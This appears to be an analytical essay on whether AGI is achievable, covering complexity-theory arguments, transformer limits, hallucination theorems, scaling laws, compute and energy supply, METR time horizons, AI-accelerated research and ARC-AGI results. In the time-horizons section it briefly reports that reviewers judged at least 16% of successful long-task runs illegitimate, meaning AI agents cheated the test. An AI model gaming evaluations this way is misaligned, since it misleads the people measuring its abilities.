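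Someone might try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that machines can't learn. One candidate is following an algorithm that scrambles messages, which people can do with pen and paper. But the task may become easy to learn if the data include the working on the paper. If the data leave out a secret key, a machine shouldn't be expected to guess the output, and another person couldn't either. A repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that the unlearnable part matters. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others, because a method whose bias suits human behaviour might succeed where a blind search would not. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that such a method exists.

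Hirahara's paper suggests another reason for doubt. In the hard cases of his theorem, a simple method (Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations) quickly finds a rule that fits the data. Hirahara notes that the hard part is deciding whether a *short* program could do the same. The difficulty therefore comes from the length limit *K*, and an engineer could learn one of these cases by allowing a longer program. Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that Ingenia can always buy more memory but will then have a new, larger *K*. The theorem does hold for the larger *K*, but its hard cases are then different distributions, while the human behaviour to be learned stays the same.

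The low standard for success also makes the theorem hard to reconcile with existing systems. A random string of five letters has about a one in 12 million chance of being "Paris", but chatbots reliably name the capital of France and answer most everyday questions as a person might. Van Rooij and colleagues say that this resemblance to people disappears under rigorous testing and that performance cannot scale up to real-world complexity. The theorem implies neither claim, because it describes what happens as *n* grows without limit and gives no size at which the difficulty begins.

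Guerzhoy objects to intractability arguments in general on the grounds that evolution produced human intelligence. If producing beings with human-level language is intractable for any physical process, then their appearance on Earth was an exponentially unlikely accident, unless the usual assumptions about NP are false. This objection is suggestive, but it shares a weakness with the argument it is meant to rebut. Intractability is about how the required resources grow with problem size, and evolution on Earth is a single success at a single size, which took billions of years. It shows that finite resources were enough, but not whether engineers could supply them.

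### What a transformer computes in one pass

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that processes all the tokens of its input in parallel. In each layer, attention lets the calculation for one token use information from other tokens. The number of layers is fixed, at around a hundred in large models, which limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence before it outputs its next token.

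Imagine five cups in a row, in the order ABCDE. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in positions 2 and 3, then 3 and 5, and finally 1 and 2. The order changes as follows:

ABCDE → CBADE → CABDE → CAEDB → ACEDB

A person would normally work this out one swap at a time. A transformer that has to answer immediately must compute the final order within its fixed number of layers, however long the list of swaps is.

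Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can compute in one pass only what a class of shallow circuits called TC⁰ can compute. A theorem David Barrington proved in the 1980s implies that these circuits cannot track five cups through arbitrarily long lists of swaps unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it. Most experts believe the two classes differ. TC⁰ circuits can track four cups or fewer.

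The limit applies to arbitrarily long lists, but lists of practical length may be manageable. A network can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, so that a thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers can solve problems of this type if their depth grows just as slowly. If each round needs only a few layers, a large model has enough layers for very long lists. This result doesn't establish whether training would find the right weights.

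Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) studied function composition in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*. Suppose a prompt lists the mother of each of *n* people and then each mother's birthplace, and asks where Ada's mother was born. A single attention layer has to gather the birthplaces before it has identified Ada's mother, so it must carry forward a summary of the whole list. The list can contain about *n* log₂ *n* bits of information, but a layer with *H* attention heads, each passing on *d* numbers of *p* bits, can carry only about *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits. With 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the layer can carry about 198,000 bits, so it must start to make mistakes at about 14,000 people.

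This proof doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but it applies only to transformers with one layer. *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) extended the approach to several layers and longer chains of functions.

A chain of thought removes much of the difficulty. The model can write down the name of Ada's mother and then look up the mother's birthplace, or write the order of the cups after each swap. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the benefit depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input. Logarithmic growth adds little. If the steps grow in proportion to the length, a transformer can track the cups. If they can grow as any fixed power of the length, it can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

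These results apply to idealized transformers, and they show that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them. Still, they show that the one-pass limits, contrary to a common inference, don't necessarily apply to a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, as current systems routinely do. Problems that need many steps in sequence still take time, because they need many tokens.

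### Must language models make things up?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) defined the term more broadly, as any output that differs from the correct one, and proved that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible task.

The proof numbers all the language models in question *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on, and numbers all possible prompts the same way. It then constructs a task by choosing a correct answer for each prompt in turn. The correct answer to prompt 1 differs from *h*₁'s output, the correct answer to prompt 2 differs from the outputs of both *h*₁ and *h*₂, and the pattern continues. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about infinitely many prompts.

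The theorem implies little about questions that people actually ask, because the task is constructed to defeat those particular models. If human thought is a computation, the same construction yields a task on which every person is wrong infinitely often. Answering "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination under this definition, because it differs from the correct answer. Looking things up helps only if the source contains the answers to the constructed task. A model with a fixed encyclopedia is still a model, so it can be added to the list of models that the task is constructed to defeat.

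*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical result about pretrained models. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them in its training data. The share of such facts that appear exactly once indicates how many others never appear. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, provided it always answers and its probabilities fit the data reasonably well.

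Such a model could avoid the errors by abstaining, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses three points, a guess that is right with probability *p* scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3 on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 75%.

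OpenAI's summary of the paper shows how much abstaining can reduce errors. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. A later model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The later model gave almost as many correct answers but made only about a third as many errors. A model with a search tool can do better still because it can look up facts it never learned, such as a person's birthday, although it may pick the wrong page or misread the right one.

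Kalai and colleagues also note that a program could avoid hallucination altogether if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, did arithmetic with a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else, but it would not be very useful. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes that every AI system faces a similar trade-off, and states it as the inequality *C* × *S* ≤ *k*. *C* is one minus the system's highest probability of error on any input, *S* measures the complexity of its range of inputs and outputs, and *k* is a constant below 1.

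The general idea is plausible, but the formula has problems. A system that always gives the same wrong answer to one prompt has a *C* of zero, even if it answers a trillion others correctly. *C* therefore cannot distinguish an excellent system from a useless one. Taken literally, the inequality also rules out certainty for any system whose *S* is at least 1, and even modest programs would exceed that. Floridi presents the inequality as a conjecture and suspects that it may turn out to be an empirical regularity. As with Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, the impossibility of perfect reliability would not rule out a machine that matches people.

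### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many limits on what computers can do depend on unproved assumptions, and in October 2026 AI refuted one of the most widely used, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. Each condition names three variables, as in "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Trying every combination of values takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some constant *c* above zero. A strong version added that, as each condition names more variables, no method stays much faster than trying every combination.

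OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on October 26, 2026, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). A computer had checked the proof, and researchers posted simpler ones within days, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that an internal model had found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than *n*, which contradicts the hypothesis. The strong version of the hypothesis is also false, because it implies the ordinary one.

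This affects several results about how much computation attention requires. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work, and a million tokens require about a trillion comparisons. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) uses the strong hypothesis to argue that no method can compute attention substantially faster, even approximately, once the numbers in the calculation exceed a certain size. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) makes a similar argument about faster replacements for attention, such as Mamba. It shows that a transformer can find the most similar pair in a collection of documents, but that no model running in substantially less than quadratic time can do so if the hypothesis holds.

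The strong hypothesis no longer supports either argument. Their conclusions may still be true, because losing a reason to doubt that a fast method exists does not show that one exists. The document result can also rest on a separate conjecture, that finding two perpendicular vectors in a large collection takes roughly quadratic time. The strong hypothesis implies this conjecture, but no known argument shows that the conjecture is false if the hypothesis is.

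| Result | Unproved assumption | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Ingenia theorem (van Rooij and colleagues) | No fast randomized method solves every problem in NP | None |
| One-pass limit on tracking swaps (Merrill and Sabharwal) | TC⁰ and NC¹ differ | None |
| One-layer limit on composing functions (Peng and colleagues) | None | None |
| Hallucination on some task (Xu and colleagues) | None | None |
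| Quadratic cost of attention (Alman and Song) | Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis | Loses its support |
| Quadratic cost of comparing documents (Alman and Yu) | Strong hypothesis, or the conjecture about vectors | Depends on the conjecture alone |

The Ingenia theorem still holds because it relies on a weaker assumption. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the intractability they prove as NP-hardness. Their reduction turns a fast learning method into a fast randomized method for Perfect-vs-Chance, so they need to assume only that no fast randomized method solves every problem in NP. Hirahara also proved NP-hardness without using the Exponential Time Hypothesis, although he cites earlier work by Rahul Ilango on a related problem that did use it.

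A method can refute the hypothesis and still be slow. Suppose a method took 2^√*n* steps. At *n* = 100 it would need only 1,024 steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every choice. But at *n* = 10,000 it would also need about 10³⁰ steps, and as *n* grows, the number of steps eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. Whether every problem in NP has a fast method remains open.

The refutation does weaken one of van Rooij and colleagues' conclusions, that scaling up to realistic situations would require an astronomical amount of resources. NP-hardness alone does not establish that the computation needed to solve a problem grows exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the standard reason for expecting exponential growth. Some NP-hard problems may therefore need only a manageable amount of computation up to sizes that matter in practice.

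### Worst cases and particular problems

Proving that a problem is hard in general does not show that a particular case of it is hard. Guerzhoy compares the Ingenia theorem to declaring a particular logic puzzle intractable because 3-SAT is NP-hard. The puzzle's difficulty depends on its own conditions. If each condition names only two variables, a computer can solve the puzzle quickly even if it is large.

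Mathematics offers a similar case. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) discusses a theory of the real numbers in which a computer can, in principle, decide every statement. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that the time this takes grows exponentially in the worst case, so the paper classes finding proofs in this theory as intractable. Their result depends on no unproved assumption and still stands. AI systems could nevertheless prove long-standing conjectures in 2026, because the result does not establish how hard any given conjecture is.

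A forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further and says that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI or people can do. This is too strong, because modern encryption relies on problems that computer scientists believe to be hard for almost every randomly chosen key, so an attacker cannot expect to get an easy case. If learning human abilities were hard in this way, it would be a serious obstacle to AGI. Showing that it is would require a mathematical description of those abilities, which nobody has.

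## Will data, chips, energy or diminishing returns halt progress?

Even if no theorem rules out AGI, companies could run out of the resources to build it. Larger models need more data, chips and electricity, and the scaling laws that led companies to build them also show how quickly those needs grow.

### What the scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), who trained over 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their formula is

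L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. A/Nᵃ is the extra error from the network's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra error from limited data. The constants A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

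*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found mistakes in the original fit and corrected the constants to E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, *a* = 0.348 and *b* = 0.366. The first row below uses the size and training data of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model. Each later row has ten times the weights and data of the row before, which takes about 100 times as much computation.

| Weights | Training tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited data | Total error |
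|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.016 | 0.014 | 1.848 |

The first hundredfold increase in computation lowers the error by 0.088, or about 4%, and the next lowers it by 0.039. Returns diminish, but the formula contains no point at which progress stops. Each hundredfold increase removes more than half of the error remaining above E. Progress would stop only if the inputs stopped growing and better methods no longer made up for it.

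### How error relates to ability

A model's average error can fall only slightly even when its reasoning improves a lot, because most tokens are easy or have little to do with reasoning. Suppose one token in 500 depends on a difficult inference, and a larger model raises the probability of the right token there from 1% to 99%. The larger model almost always makes an inference that the smaller one almost never made, yet the average error falls by less than 0.01.

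Small improvements also have larger effects on long tasks. An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. Cutting that error rate to 0.1% raises its success rate to 90%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team also found that small reductions in error can change behaviour disproportionately, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*.

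But the error can also fall because a model gets better at predicting page layouts or stock phrases, which would add little to its general ability. The formula doesn't distinguish between these cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error (reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

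A model's capability can also rise without a fall in its pretraining error. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal pretraining errors but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The scaling law describes only pretraining, so it cannot show that deep learning as a whole is nearing its limits.

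### The supply of text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it all up between 2026 and 2032. The largest model in the table would need almost half of the central estimate, and another tenfold increase would exceed the top of the range.

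According to the formula, though, running out of text would leave the error only slightly higher than it would be with unlimited text. At 300 trillion tokens, limited data adds about 0.011 to the total error, so more text could not lower the total by more than that. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, and even a fall of 0.011 might matter, but the formula gives no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly.

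Developers can also get more from the same amount of text by choosing it better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of training methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better text reduced the computation needed to reach a given test performance by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for better models and training methods. They tested only small training runs, so the ratio may differ for the largest models.

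Reinforcement learning depends less on human text, but it needs tasks with reliable graders. Such tasks are plentiful in mathematics and programming but harder to find for work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

### Chips and electricity

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for making models run on less memory, based his argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) on hardware. He starts by pointing out that computation is physical. A chip has to move numbers from memory to the circuits that process them, and larger memories are slower and farther away. Steady gains in AI need exponentially growing resources, and for years chips improved fast enough to supply them.

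Dettmers argues that the performance a graphics chip delivers for its price peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features engineers can add only once, such as lower precision. Storing a number in 8 bits instead of 16 roughly doubles how many numbers a chip can handle, and 4 bits doubles it again, but precision can't go much lower. He thought that scaling might have only one or two years left. He also counts useful physical work as part of AGI, which makes his target harder than matching people at cognitive tasks.

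Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, replied in *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) that developers were far from making full use of the chips they already had. Recent training runs used only about 20% of their chips' theoretical capacity for arithmetic. The models on sale also reflected hardware installed a year or more earlier, while companies were building much larger clusters.

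Fu's reply is stronger for the next few years than for the long run. Raising the share from 20% to 60% would triple the computation, but a company can do that only once, and each step down the table requires 100 times as much computation. Dettmers's argument concerns how much computation a dollar buys. It doesn't limit how much companies spend or how much computation a given ability requires.

That requirement has been falling quickly. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concludes that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls severalfold each year, though it calls the estimates incredibly uncertain. If the requirement fell by a factor of three each year, then after about four years the same chips could achieve what would have taken 100 times as many at the start.

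However, software progress may depend on hardware. Some new algorithms help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones, so a freeze on computing power could also slow the discovery of better methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but thinks the slowdown would probably be small, because companies seem to measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time.

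Electricity supply is growing far more slowly than AI companies have been enlarging their models. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026). The International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). The agency identifies delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as the main constraints, and it expects companies to build fewer data centres than they have planned.

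The projection amounts to growth of about 16% a year. At that rate, electricity use would take 32 years to rise a hundredfold. Training runs can grow faster for a while if companies buy more efficient chips or devote a larger share of their power to training. These figures are a good reason to expect the growth of computation to slow, but not to expect it to stop before 2030.

### Multiplying the chances of many steps

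Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) combined such obstacles into a single probability in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They listed ten things that must all happen for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people do | 40% |
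| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a long delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

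These probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made each one conditional on the earlier steps, so multiplying them is correct despite the common objection that the steps are not independent. But the numbers are hard to choose, because a forecaster can easily accept a condition formally and still give the figure that seems right for today's world. If researchers had already invented AGI that learned faster than people do, for example, investors would have an enormous incentive to pay for chips and power, and the AGI could help design chips and robots.

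The result is very sensitive to these conditional probabilities. If the chance of inventing the algorithms stays at 60% but each of the next four steps has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the total rises from 0.4% to about 9%, which is still low but 23 times as high. Opponents need to argue that the larger probabilities are right, because pointing out that the steps are related is not enough.

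Even if the original figure is right, it applies to a demanding kind of AGI, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at no more than human cost. A machine could match people across cognitive tasks while remaining expensive, scarce and without a body. Their argument also covers only the period before a set date, so it supports a long delay rather than a permanent stop.

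### Time horizons

Tests of what AI systems can do give more direct evidence of whether progress has slowed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the time horizon, the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR has skilled professionals attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. METR then runs the AI six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time people needed. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

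The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

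Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later, sooner than Cotra had expected (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the test's tasks are long enough to make the model fail. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

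METR originally found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. As of October 2026, it estimated a doubling time of about 129 days for models released after 2023, with an interval from 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That is about sevenfold growth a year. The records show no slowdown up to the point where the test stops working, but they leave out the newest leading models.

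In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend look faster than it was, but it doesn't explain the growth since GPT-5, which was already well past 30 minutes. Cheating is a more serious problem for recent figures. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

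The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic grading, and they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In an earlier study summarized in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a standard test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six leading models, tested on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

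Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR-style estimates. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons he derived from the models' scores on a general capability index were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. By his numbers, the internal horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Some of this gap may come from vague or impossible requests, which can make an 80% success rate hard to reach at any task length. His data are strong evidence against reading a horizon as the amount of ordinary work an AI can take over. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew from June to October, but much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict.

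### The fall in pretraining error in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its pretraining errors going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that progress in prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI. OpenAI measured the errors on a fixed sample of its own code that it held back from training, so they aren't comparable with those in the scaling-law table.

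*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record for METR. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's level to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate.

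This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining had reached its limit. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that there was a long plateau, with GPT-5.2 scoring about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Someone who saw only those results might reasonably have concluded that pretraining had reached its limit. Over the same period, OpenAI's models improved greatly through reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought.

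The acceleration may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then solved the problem and applied all the research accumulated in the meantime at once. Greg Brockman described the model released around the turning point in similar terms. If this is right, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone. The philosopher Toby Ord says the shape could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the error, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small.

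Error falling seven times faster also doesn't mean that ability is growing seven times faster. General capability indexes, which combine results from many tests, show no matching change in trend. To explain this gap, METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they turn extra output, such as a longer chain of thought, into better results, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic has since released its own record, which also shows falling error. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes that pretraining error doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

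### AI's contribution to AI research

Diminishing returns apply to research as well as to data and chips. Each improvement in efficiency tends to be harder to find than the last, so a fixed number of researchers would make slower progress every year. Companies maintained the pace by hiring more people and buying more chips. If AI can now do some of the researchers' work, it could offset diminishing returns much faster than hiring can.

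METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study of whether this is happening. METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and concluded that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3, and that it guessed AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports these conclusions.

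The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of a capability index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from every developer. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), a blogger's page of short posts, offers another explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted the technique later, which would explain the acceleration without AI systems contributing to the research.

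If AI did double the pace, it must have made researchers far more productive, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. If each had contributed half and training runs kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computation for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress would take nine times as much labour.

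Cotra roughly estimates a tenfold increase in effective labour, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. The staff reports only weakly support the estimate, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR (2026) advised caution about earlier self-reports of twofold and fourfold gains, and about Anthropic's finding that its staff merged eight times as much code, since more code doesn't necessarily mean more research.

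In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computation and investment.

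A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile unless much changed in between or Kavukcuoglu was counting help that doesn't show up in the index. The October finding deserves more weight because it includes measurements.

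AI has not taken over the research at Anthropic either. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged that the model was a substantial advance on tasks with checkable answers but probably could not fully automate AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a twofold speed-up would refute the strongest form of the view that extra labour is nearly useless because computing power for experiments is scarce. The shortage could still become severe later, as AI supplies more labour to share the same chips.

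## Which reasoning abilities was deep learning said to lack, and does it still lack them?

Critics of deep learning have also said that its systems lacked particular mental abilities, most often abstraction, composition, long chains of reasoning and coping with novelty. They predicted that larger networks would lack them too. These claims are easier to test than claims about every possible machine.

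### The lists of missing abilities

Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 about what might keep deep learning from reaching human-level intelligence. Fifteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and most of the others were psychologists, philosophers, mathematicians or neuroscientists. Between them they named 40 limitations. When Cremer published the results in 2021, she traced much of the disagreement to five open questions:

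- Do networks form abstract concepts?
- Do they generalize well beyond their training data?
- Can they build causal models that explain what they observe?
- Will the ability to plan emerge from training?
- Does a learner have to act on the world, or is observing it enough?

The interviews took place just before OpenAI released GPT-3, and parts of the list were soon out of date. One item was that deep learning was not good enough at building and analyzing sentences using the rules of grammar, but chatbots now do both easily. Cremer chose the experts to get a variety of arguments, so the study doesn't show how common each view was.

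In 2018, Gary Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning, including that networks need too much data, transfer poorly to new situations and handle nested structure badly. In a 2022 article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he added that making networks larger would not give them genuine comprehension. He reviewed that article in 2024 in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* and marked most of its claims "still true".

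François Chollet, a software engineer who designs tests of machine reasoning, has a more specific theory. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes a trained network as a curve fitted to data. In his view, a language model has stored millions of small text-processing programs, and a prompt retrieves one of them or a blend of several. The model cannot put together a new program for a new problem. Chollet concludes that whether a model can solve a problem depends only on how familiar the problem is, not on how difficult it is. A model should therefore fail at even a simple puzzle if the puzzle is unlike anything in its training data.

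### Abstraction

Abstraction means finding the rule that examples share despite their surface differences. Neural networks have often relied on surface features instead. Chollet gives the example of an image classifier that labels a leopard-print sofa as a leopard because its training data contained no sofas.

In 2019 Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require very little prior knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule, different for every puzzle, turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by keeping only the largest shape and filling it with blue. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but makes the rules harder to find, often by combining several in one puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games instead of puzzles.

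| Version | Human results | AI results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 64% on average | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024); 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 60% on average | 24.03% (2025 contest winner); 91.25% (2026 contest winner) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | At least two people beat every game | Below 1% (March 2026); 62.7% for $26,000 or 99.9% for $19,000 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The human and AI figures don't always come from the same puzzles, so small differences mean little, but the change between 2024 and 2026 is far too large to be explained by differences in the puzzles. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the grand prize threshold of 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen's system scored highest.

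*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how a similar entry works. Several copies of an open language model each write a program that might turn the first grid of every pair into the second, then test it on the examples. Another copy inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It ran without internet access on four modest chips and had twelve hours for the whole set, or about three minutes per puzzle.

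This is hard to reconcile with Chollet's claim that a language model can't assemble a new program for a new problem. The model writes the programs, and the abstraction happens in the writing, though he could point out that an ordinary computer does part of the work by running them.

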